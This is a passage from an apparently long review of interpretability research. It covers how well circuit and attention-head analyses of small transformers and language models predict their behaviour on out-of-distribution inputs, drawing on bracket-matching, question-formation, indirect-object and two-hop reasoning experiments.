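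A model can answer a two-hop question without the bridge entity by associating the first entity directly with the final answer. Lin, Chen and Xu, in *Identity Bridge* (2025), found that a simple addition to the training data encourages this. An ordinary GPT-2 model trained only on single facts failed on two-hop questions. They then added a trivial task in which the model repeats a bridge entity. On their simplest dataset, the model could now answer two-hop questions, even though it had no shared layers and had never seen a fact used as the second hop. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such repetition examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning in a simplified setting.

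Lin and colleagues used a smaller network to work out why this helps. The model learns that Michelle leads to both "Michelle" and "1964", which links the two answers in its weights. Barack's wife is also "Michelle", and the simplest weights that fit these facts also link Barack to 1964. The model can then give the right year without finding Michelle first.

This works as long as Barack can lead to only one answer. If the model also has to know that his mother was born in 1942, it links Barack to both years, and the link doesn't show which year the question is about. Consistent with this, accuracy fell as the number of possible answers for each entity grew, though it fell more slowly when the researchers used small starting weights or strong weight decay. In those models, the vector for "Barack, wife" was closer to the vector for "Michelle", so the second lookup could use it more directly.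 In pretrained language models, the extra task made little difference.

Lin and colleagues found that a model can answer a two-hop question correctly even if the second fact never came second in training, which revises the original explanation. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) proposes a remedy closer to Wang and colleagues' circuit. The remedy repeats each single fact with a filler token in front, which moves the fact to the position it would have in the second half of a two-hop question.

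### Facts learned later

He and colleagues also tested whether their models could use facts learned after the main training. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 new facts, plus 8,000 old facts and the two-hop questions that joined those old facts. The models with the circuit could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately, finding the right bridge entity and then looking up the old fact as usual.

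The fake-grokked model memorised the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. Checking the middle layers for the bridge entity revealed this difference in advance, but the original OOD test didn't, because the model had done about as well as the others on it.

But when the new fact came second, the models with the circuit found the right bridge entity and then gave the wrong answer. This is surprising, because shared layers should make a single copy of each fact available to both lookups. According to He and colleagues, the models would need another long period of training or many more examples that use the new facts. The original isolated facts had also taken hundreds of thousands of steps to become usable, so shared weights may make the second lookup possible without making it work straight away.

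A researcher therefore can't predict which facts a model can combine just from knowing that it has the two-hop circuit. In ordinary models, knowing which facts the upper layers can look up is enough to predict the results correctly for all four kinds of question in the table. In models with shared layers, every fact is stored in the layers that do the second lookup, so a researcher would also have to check whether that lookup can find the fact using the bridge entity's vector.

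## Can attention patterns on familiar data predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

In the two-hop experiments, researchers saw a model fail on isolated facts and then traced its circuit to find out why. To make a prediction, a researcher instead examines the model on in-distribution (ID) data and forecasts its behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) data before running the OOD test. One correct forecast could be luck, so measuring how good such forecasts are requires many models with the same ID accuracy but different OOD behaviour.

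*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, first posted in July 2025 and since revised, is the most direct test of this kind. Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and four colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers and used their attention patterns on in-distribution data to predict which of two rules each model would follow on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues had already reported in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024) that observing attention could predict OOD behaviour on a similar bracket task.

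### Grammar that emerges late

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, had earlier linked a transformer's internals to its OOD behaviour, but more loosely. They trained models to turn English statements into questions and to change the tense of verbs. The training sentences fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure, while the OOD sentences fitted only the grammatical rule. OOD accuracy kept rising long after ID accuracy had levelled off. On the question task, it averaged below 40 per cent where earlier studies had stopped training, and 80 per cent or more by the end. Models of medium depth learned the grammatical rule most often, and very shallow and very deep ones rarely did.

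Murty and colleagues then compared three internal measures on the training data. Two of them, the size of the weights and how narrowly the heads focus their attention, grew in every model and didn't indicate which depth worked best. The third, tree-structuredness, measures how closely a computation that combines words along a tree's branches can imitate the model. It was highest at the depth that generalised best. But the comparison covered only three depths per task, and it ranks depths, not individual models. Even the models that never generalised had learned trees close to the correct grammar.

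Nothing in the transformer architecture favours trees, so it was unclear why transformers come to prefer the grammatical rule. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five training objectives to look for a cause in how the models are trained.

### Two rules for the same brackets

Victoria Li's team wanted to predict the behaviour of individual models. Their main task uses strings of opening and closing brackets. The model reads a string and answers true or false at a marker that ends it. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string. The two rules are:

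- **Equal-count:** answer true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nested:** answer true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The string "())()(" separates them:

| Position j | Symbol | Opened so far, o(j) | Closed so far, c(j) | Difference | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 5 | ) | 2 | 3 | −1 | Yes |
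| 6 | ( | 3 | 3 | 0 | No |

The equal-count rule depends only on the last row, where three brackets have opened and three have closed, so its answer is true. The nested rule's answer is false because the bracket at position 3 closes without an open bracket to match. The two rules disagree in the same way on "))((", where the first three positions all violate the nested rule.

Counting brackets and checking nesting give the same label to every training string, because each string is either properly nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different labels to all 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, so a model that only counts scores 0 per cent on them and a model that checks nesting scores 100 per cent.

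Each string has at most 40 brackets in both training and the OOD test, so unfamiliar positions, which complicated the parity experiments, can't explain a model's failure on the test. The test introduces strings that have equal counts but contain a violation, a combination that never appeared in training.

The team trained 270 transformers on this task, 15 for each of 18 combinations of settings. The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Models with the same settings differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the training data. The team trained each model on 200,000 different strings, using each string five times. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new ID strings.

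### What the models did on the new strings

When the researchers plotted the models so that those with similar OOD answers lay close together, most fell into a group that counted or a group that leaned towards nesting. The researchers take this as support for earlier claims that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between.

The counting group fits that description better than the nesting group. Sixty-six models scored zero on the OOD strings, so they answered every one as the equal-count rule would. Only three models rejected every OOD string, and only 28 scored 90 per cent or more. Most "nested" models therefore follow the nested rule approximately, and we can't predict from a model's membership in this group which strings it will get wrong.

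Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned the nested rule. Most two-layer models came close to it, and three-layer models ranged from pure counting to nearly perfect nesting. As in the grammar experiments, intermediate depth favoured the structural rule most. Weight decay made models with the same settings behave more alike, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting and two-layer models towards nesting. All the two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned the nested rule. This difference between depths is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay simply selects the simpler rule, unless which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth. The number of heads per layer made no detectable difference.

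Chance also had a large effect. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data moved OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, while ID accuracy stayed the same. The team also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that tracked parity perfectly, which all scored above 60 per cent on the OOD strings.

Training time also matters. Models that settled on counting could do so as soon as they mastered the ID strings, but those that settled on nesting often did so much later. Only 53 per cent of the transformers settled, meaning that their OOD accuracy stayed at or below 20 per cent, or at or above 80 per cent, for almost all of the rest of training. For many of the others, the final OOD score therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

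### Judging by the first symbol

A small third group of models answered true to OOD strings that began with an opening bracket and false to those that began with a closing bracket. About 55 per cent of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55 per cent. All of them were among the 30 models, out of 270, that had one layer and no weight decay.

Something else must have determined their ID answers, since this heuristic alone would score only 75 per cent on ID strings. The team suggests that the heuristic remains in a vestigial circuit, which was useful early in training but is no longer needed. The rest of the model suppresses this circuit on ID strings but not on OOD strings, where it determines the answer.

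Two observations support this. First, the group disappears with weight decay, which tends to remove parts that a network doesn't need. In modular arithmetic with corrupted labels, for example, *To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that stronger weight decay left a smaller proportion of memorising neurons. Second, one-layer models that ended up counting often passed through a stage where their OOD accuracy was about 55 per cent. The team saved the weights at only a few points in training, but at those points one-layer models with this accuracy almost always judged by the first symbol. Two- and three-layer models passed through the same accuracy without using this heuristic, so accuracy alone would not have identified it.

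The team did not locate the circuit, and the models may not be switching between rules. The single rule "answer true if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket" would produce exactly what these models did. It is right on every ID string, since a string that begins with a closing bracket is never nested. On the OOD strings the counts are always equal, so only the first symbol can affect the answer.

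This reading is compatible with a leftover circuit, because the first-symbol check could be the leftover. It also explains why the check would be hard to find with ID data. Counting alone determines every ID answer, so removing the check would change none of them. A researcher who ran ablations on ID strings would conclude that the check did nothing and predict that the model only counts, which is wrong for about 55 per cent of the OOD strings.

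### Heads that track violations

To predict which rule a model follows, the team measured how much attention each head gives to each bracket from the end marker, where the model produces its answer. Counting gives the right answer for every training string, so a model can fit the training data without locating the violations. If a head still attends differently to violations than to other positions, the model may be computing something closer to the nested rule.

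A head tracks violations on a string only if some threshold t perfectly separates the attention weights on violations from those on all other positions. Either every violation is at or above t and every other position is below it, or the reverse. On "())()(", a head might give positions 3 and 5, the violations, a weight of 0.4 each and the other four positions 0.05 each. The head tracks violations on this string because any threshold between 0.05 and 0.4 separates the two groups. If the weight on position 5 fell to 0.04, no threshold would work and the string would count as a failure.

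A hierarchical head does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Nested strings have no violations, so the model should reject every such string in the in-distribution data because its counts are unequal.

Almost all the hierarchical heads were of two types:

- A **violation-detecting head** gives more attention to the violations, whatever the rest of the string is like.
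- A **sign-matching head** gives more attention to the violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't.

On the ID strings, the last bracket is a violation exactly when the string has more closing than opening brackets. A sign-matching head therefore picks out the positions where the balance of brackets has the same sign as at the end of the string. Among models with at least one hierarchical head, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type, 8 per cent both and 2 per cent neither.

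### How well the heads predict the rule

The team turned this into a yes-or-no forecast for the 180 models with two or three layers. They predicted that a model would follow the nested rule, defined here as scoring above 50 per cent on the OOD strings, if it had at least one hierarchical head on ID data. The forecast had a precision of 0.96, so 96 per cent of the models predicted to follow the rule did so. Its recall was 0.68, so it identified 68 per cent of the models that followed the rule.

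A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence for nesting, but its absence is much weaker evidence for counting, because nearly a third of the nesting models had no head that met the definition. The team cites earlier theoretical work showing that a transformer can match brackets even if its heads spread their attention almost uniformly. Such a model must store the information about nesting somewhere other than in its attention pattern.

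Classifying heads by their attention on the OOD strings instead of the ID strings did not improve the predictions, even though violations decide the answer only on the OOD strings. With the OOD strings, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.53.

High precision is less impressive if most of the models nest anyway, as most two-layer ones did. A fairer test compares predictions from attention patterns with predictions from only a model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The team compared them using AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen one that doesn't nest, which is 0.5 for guessing.

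| Information used | AUROC on held-out models | AUROC on settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On held-out models, the training settings predicted better than the attention heads did, putting 5 per cent of pairs in the wrong order rather than 15 per cent. Someone who has already trained and tested many models with two layers and strong weight decay does not need to inspect the next one to know that it will almost certainly nest.

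A new combination of settings has no such record, and the settings then predicted little better than chance. Predictions based on the heads still put 73 per cent of pairs in the right order. This result favours interpretability most, because a researcher with a new kind of model usually has no earlier models with tested OOD behaviour to compare it with. But these predictions were wrong for more than a quarter of pairs, so they are not much of a safeguard for any single model.

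Hierarchical heads also help predict OOD accuracy among models with the same depth and weight decay. In every multilayer combination of these settings with mixed OOD results, three-quarters of the models with a hierarchical head did at least as well as the typical model without one. The difference was statistically significant among all two-layer models, among all three-layer models, and within at least one combination, three layers with weight decay of 0.001. Depth and weight decay can't explain which models nest within a combination, so chance differences between training runs must leave traces in the attention patterns.

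### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

If the hierarchical heads carried out the nested rule, removing their attention patterns should make models worse at applying it. The team tested this by forcing every head in a model to attend equally to all earlier positions. Each head could still copy information, but it could no longer favour violations or any other positions. The team changed all heads at once so that every model received the same treatment, however many hierarchical heads it had.

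Making attention uniform lowered OOD accuracy, as expected, in models whose heads detected violations on the OOD strings, but raised it in models whose heads were sign-matching on those strings. Both types of head predicted about equally well that a model nests, but the attention pattern of sign-matching heads kept the model from following its rule more closely. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern did too, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of perfectly uniform attention.

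The definition of sign-matching suggests how the harm could arise. No OOD string ends on a violation, so a head that works as it did in training attends to positions without violations and misses the evidence against the string. Uniform attention would let the head read from the violations too. This is only a possible explanation, because the team did not trace what the heads copy. They suggest that the heads are either a by-product of learning the nested rule or a part that malfunctions on OOD data. They don't think the heads are vestigial, because weight decay makes them more common.

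Heads can also change type. For example, a quarter of sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on OOD strings. Of the heads that tracked violations on ID strings, 77 per cent still did so on OOD strings. The unusual makeup of the OOD strings may contribute to these changes. No training string that ended in balance contained a violation, so the heads had not been trained where to attend when one did.

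The ablation result depends on how the models are grouped. When the team grouped them by their heads' behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, ablation raised accuracy for one type and lowered it for the other. When they grouped them by in-distribution (ID) behaviour, which the forecast uses, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both. A researcher with only ID data could use a sign-matching head to predict nesting, but couldn't tell from the head's type whether the head would help or hinder the model on OOD strings.

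Ablations on ID data would not have answered the question either. Uniform attention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5 per cent on average, and the correlation between a model's drops in ID and OOD accuracy was just 0.24. The team suggests that models have backup circuits which compensate for the damage on ID strings but become unreliable on OOD strings. Another possible reason is that counting alone is enough to classify every ID string, so a model could lose its ability to check nesting with almost no drop in ID accuracy. Either way, an ablation with no effect on ID data is weak evidence that the ablated part doesn't matter.

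The team concludes that an interpretation can be useful for prediction even if it fails causal tests. The bracket result shows that this is possible, but not that it is common. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that features with a causal role were the most robust predictors of whether language models would be correct.

### Turning statements into questions

The July 2025 version of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* covered one classification task. The revised version adds English question formation, the task that Murty and colleagues had used. The model reads a statement and must turn it into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front.

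The set-up follows Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. One of their ID sentences is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." A model can form the question by moving the first auxiliary, which is the linear rule, or the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the hierarchical rule. Both rules move "does", so both are right. In the OOD sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about singing. The two rules now produce different questions:

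| Rule | Auxiliary it moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | doesn't | "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" |
| Hierarchical | does | "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" |

Qin and colleagues found that training runs with a stable OOD score always ended near 0 or 100 per cent, and that the mix of training sentences affected which of the two they reached. In other runs, the OOD score swung throughout training while ID accuracy stayed perfect. The clean division into two rules therefore applies to models that have stabilised on one of them.

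Victoria Li's team analysed 79 transformers, each with six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters. All had perfect ID accuracy. They shared an architecture and training objective and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so depth and weight decay could not predict which rule a model would follow, although they had done so in the bracket experiment. The OOD score was the average probability that a model gave to the main clause's auxiliary as the first word of the question.

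This time the team looked for heads in the first three layers that attend from the marker where the question begins to the main auxiliary. A head qualified if it gave that auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80 per cent of ID sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had at least one such head, and these models had higher OOD scores on average. The gap remained when the team varied both thresholds over a wide range, though it was not statistically significant at every setting.

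As a forecast of the hierarchical rule, the presence of such a head had a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.76. How good that precision is depends on how many of the models were hierarchical to begin with, and the reported figures are enough to work this out. A precision of 0.76 among 59 flagged models means about 45 correct forecasts. If those 45 are 85 per cent of all the hierarchical models, there were about 53 of them, or 67 per cent of the 79. The rest of the counts follow:

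| | Hierarchical rule | Not hierarchical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the head** | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| **No such head** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 53 | 26 | 79 |

Calling every model hierarchical would be right for 67 per cent of them, or about 53 of the 79. Among models with the head, 76 per cent were hierarchical, which is a modest gain. Using the head to forecast all 79 models gives about 57 correct predictions. Only about 40 per cent of the 20 models without the head were hierarchical, so the head does separate the models to some extent, but 20 models are too few to estimate that percentage precisely.

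The head's attention pattern is also ambiguous. In every ID sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that finds the main verb and a head that finds the first auxiliary would have the same attention pattern on all the ID data, just as the two heads in the digit exercise did on 2, 4, 7. The pattern predicts the hierarchical rule somewhat better than chance, but ID attention can't establish the obvious explanation, that the head has identified the main clause. In the bracket task, by contrast, the heads separated positions by a property that the counting rule never uses.

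Ablation gave no sign that these heads produce the hierarchical answers. In the 59 models that had them, replacing the heads' attention with its average pattern raised OOD accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and making it uniform lowered it by 0.7 points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and ID accuracy remained perfect in every model. The paper's main text overstates this result by describing it as causal evidence that aligns with the prediction. Unlike the ablation of sign-matching heads, this one didn't produce the opposite of what was predicted, but it didn't support a causal role for the heads either. They may be a side effect of whatever produces the hierarchical rule, or other heads may do the same job when these are ablated.

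### Where the method would be hard to use

Victoria Li's team presents the work as a proof of concept and lists several reasons why it may not carry over to larger models. Both tasks have a clearly correct rule, and the team could train hundreds of models to look for patterns across them. Individual attention heads and random variation between training runs have less influence in larger models, though they still have some. Meaningful structures are also harder to recognise when nobody knows which OOD behaviours are possible.

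The first-symbol models illustrate this last difficulty even in a toy task. The team had the nested rule in mind from the start and based its definition of a hierarchical head on it. It had no matching definition for the first-symbol heuristic, which it discovered by looking at OOD answers. The forecast covered only models with two or three layers, so it was never tested on the first-symbol models. If it had included them, the evaluation would have counted them as nested, because their OOD accuracy of about 55 per cent was just above the cutoff.

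## Does an explanation built on familiar inputs hold on unfamiliar ones?

The bracket and question experiments used attention heads as signs of what a model would do. Many interpretability researchers also want to explain how a model computes its answers, so that they can work out what it will do on a new input. They build these explanations from familiar inputs, so an explanation can match the model on those inputs and still leave out something that matters on unfamiliar ones.

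### Running the explanation as a model

Friedman and colleagues tested this by turning explanations into working models. If an attention head uses only four features of its input, a copy of the model that keeps only those four should give the same answers. The researchers could then compare the original and the copy on the same strings.

The two-layer transformers read strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep in training. After "([{<>", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed (here 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3). The second layer's attention head then attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In this string that is the "{" at depth 3, so the model answers "}".

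The researchers simplified this second head in three ways. The first two methods use the head's query and key vectors, collected on 1,000 training strings. In the first, the researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which these vectors vary most, and kept only the top few. In the second, they clustered the vectors into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of its group. The third method, one-hot attention, needs no data and puts all the head's attention on the position with the highest score.

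With only four of the 32 directions, the SVD copy almost always gave the same answer as the original model on strings whose structure had appeared in training. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types. On new structures, the copy often disagreed with the original, which still handled them well, so anyone who relied on the copy would have underestimated the model.

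The copy went wrong because it retained only a coarse version of depth. One of the strongest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which is useful because the distance between a bracket and its match always has the same parity. In "([{<>", however, "(" and "{" are both at odd depths, 1 and 3, so a head that can tell only odd from even might pick "(" instead of "{" and answer ")". The copy tended to make this kind of mistake, attending to positions whose depth was wrong by an even number. This error can't show up in strings nested no more than two deep, because they contain only one odd depth and one even depth.

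Friedman and colleagues call the strings with familiar structures in-distribution, but those strings are unusually easy. None is longer than 30 symbols, while training strings could have hundreds. There are so many possible structures that almost every new string drawn from the training distribution has an unfamiliar one. Results on such strings were nearly the same as on long strings with new structures. The copy therefore already failed on ordinary in-distribution data, and a random held-out test would have revealed the failure.

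Deeper nesting is a real shift in distribution. A copy of the model that kept eight directions reproduced many of the original's mistakes at familiar depths, but did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The researchers suggest that the model represents deep nesting partly in directions that hardly vary on shallower strings, so SVD discards them. No in-distribution test could have revealed this loss, because no training string was that deep.

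The copy with one-hot attention had the opposite error. It matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better, apparently because its attention no longer spread to the wrong brackets. A simplified copy therefore understates the original's performance when the simplification removes something the model needs, and overstates it when the simplification removes something that interferes.

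The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer models that had learned to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified copies matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java, possibly because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

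### Many attention patterns can match brackets

Friedman and colleagues studied a head with a pattern that people could read. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that a transformer can match brackets without a readable pattern. They asked what the second layer must do to match brackets correctly in strings of every length if the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth.

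Their answer is a balance condition. A matched pair such as "[]" makes no difference to which bracket must close next, so the contributions of its two brackets to the head's output have to cancel. Suppose they don't, and each pair leaves a small residue r. If v is the contribution of everything else, then after n such pairs the head's total is

v + n·r.

The model rescales this total to a fixed length. When n is large, the rescaled total is almost all residue, and the model can no longer determine which bracket to close. The model is correct at every length only if r = 0.

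This condition restricts the sum of the contributions, but not where the head attends. In "([]", a head that attends equally to all three brackets can add up their contributions, and those of "[" and "]" cancel, leaving only that of "(". Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate correctly nested strings of any length. They also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

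Ordinary training also produces varied attention patterns. The researchers trained models from 40 random starting points on strings with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the models were at least 97 per cent accurate on ID strings. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 expected of random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when the researchers replaced the first layer with a fixed encoding of type and depth, so the variety depends partly on how much freedom the architecture allows.

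The lack of a readable pattern therefore proves little. This may explain why some of the nesting models in the previous section had no hierarchical head.

The balance condition was more informative about out-of-distribution behaviour. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, models that violated it more tended to be less accurate. An extra training objective reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. But that objective rewarded the model for giving the same answers with and without a block of matched brackets at the front. This taught the desired behaviour directly, so the improvement can't be credited to the attention head alone.

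### A published circuit on new sentences

One of the most closely studied language-model circuits is the one GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". According to the published account, the circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote sentences on which this procedure should fail. In one version they inserted "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. In another they mentioned Mary three times. They measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John", both in the full model and in the circuit with everything else ablated:

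| Mentions of Mary | Mary's lead, full model | Mary's lead, circuit alone | Circuit's lead divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still gives the right name a higher probability on the new sentences. Its lead of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". The circuit alone does even better, although its supposed algorithm cannot choose between two repeated names.

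The ablation gives the circuit this advantage. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the signals on all other connections with their averages. The original circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from the second "Mary", because Mary was mentioned only once in the sentences used to find the circuit. These heads therefore detect only John's repetition, and the circuit always suppresses John, the wrong answer. In the full model, several of these heads respond about equally to both repetitions.

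When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more connections for each extra mention of Mary. These circuits had leads 77 and 78 per cent as large as the model's. They did not fully explain how the model chooses between the repeated names, but they traced part of the choice to an early head that attends mainly to whichever name came first.

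The list of heads therefore carried over well to unfamiliar inputs, but the two obvious ways of using it to predict the model's behaviour were wrong in opposite directions. The verbal description of the algorithm implied that the model would fail, while the isolated circuit implied that it would do almost as well as on familiar inputs.

A milder change had a smaller effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in such sentences but kept the pattern of names. The right name's lead fell only from 3.73 to 3.47, and the main heads contributed about as much as before. The effects of finer features within the model varied more, with some getting stronger and others weaker. The explanation of the circuit doesn't involve places or objects, so it should hold under this kind of change.

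### What the search method adds

Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove this dependence by running a search 1,000 times. Each run leaves out a random part of the examples, and the final circuit contains only components that nearly all runs select. If p is the chance of leaving out each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, the choice of these components is guaranteed, with 99.9 per cent confidence, to survive up to

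r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes to the set of examples, rounded down. For image classifiers, the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The guarantee therefore covers one change to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, they could guarantee stability under as many as 59 changes to 100 prompts, but with p = 0.99, so each run saw only about one prompt on average.

The guarantee says how the circuit responds to different search examples. It doesn't imply that the circuit will match the model on a different distribution. Anani and colleagues tested OOD accuracy separately:

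| OOD test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects with distracting clauses (GPT-2 small) | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers (ResNet-101) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

They interpret the improvement as a sign that certification removes components which respond to misleading cues. But a circuit that is right 94 per cent of the time is a poor description of a model that is right 7 per cent of the time. The image test also favours circuits because each one is tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. The certified circuits may well contain the features needed for the right answer, but this doesn't show whether the full model will rely on them OOD.

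Comparing circuits between models raises a similar problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model with 75 per cent of its weights forced to zero. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, about the same as for two lists that share eight of their ten heads.

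Most of this agreement came from a rule for breaking ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose among them in list order, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, less than one shared head on average. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by score. The same extracted circuits could therefore support the claim that the models worked alike or the claim that they didn't.

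The circuits did, however, identify components that mattered more for combining proof steps than for performing them separately. Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the separate steps. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate steps stayed above 99 per cent.

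Researchers can judge circuits by their faithfulness scores, which measure how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four search methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

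They blame the same kind of distortion that affected the indirect-object test, where replacing the rest of the model gives the circuit inputs it wouldn't normally receive. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the better circuit scored higher in 96. Their own measure of which circuit is better also relies on replacing outside signals, so it has the same problem. The new prompts came from the same distribution as the old ones, so a good faithfulness score can be misleading even on familiar inputs.

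### Predicting one model's mistakes

Instead of assuming that a mechanism carries over, Huang and colleagues checked whether it was working on each new input to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows on sentences about John and Mary:

1. Start with an algorithm that the model is known to use. Here, it works out whether the right name came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the name in that position.
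2. Find where the model stores the position. Using familiar sentences that the model gets right, search for directions in its activations that can be copied from one sentence into another and change the answer as the algorithm predicts.
3. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence and copy its activation in those directions into many of the familiar ones. If the model chose the first name in the new sentence, the copied value should make it answer "John" instead of "Mary" in the old one, where John comes first.
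4. Count how often this happens.

The simplest version of the score is

score = familiar sentences that give the predicted answer / familiar sentences tried.

A high score means the stored position is enough to produce the model's answer in other sentences too, so the method predicts the answer is right. A low score suggests the answer came from something else. The method can take the expected position from the model's own answer, so it doesn't need the correct answer. It also doesn't need examples of the model's mistakes.

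Value probing uses the same directions but takes less compute. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar sentences to read the stored value, such as "first" or "second", then use its confidence on a new sentence as the score. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, they expect the model to be right. If it gives 0.55, the activation is near the boundary between the two values and a mistake is more likely.

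They compared these methods with the model's own confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe, a classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The OOD tests changed details that should not affect the answer. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROC on familiar inputs and then on unfamiliar ones, using the best version of confidence in each case:

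| Task and change | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
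| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The ordinary probe was the best of these methods on familiar inputs in two of the four tasks, but it lost most of its advantage over chance when the inputs changed. Counterfactual simulation held up much better. However, its result on prices depended on comparing the meaning of the whole answer, and a version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.62 with the new currency.

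Part of the advantage comes from which directions the probe reads. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the directions that store the position, its AUROC on names from another language rose from 0.61 to 0.81. Copying the value into other sentences accounts for the remaining rise to 1.00. On the exam questions and the instruction task, training the probe on those directions made almost no difference.

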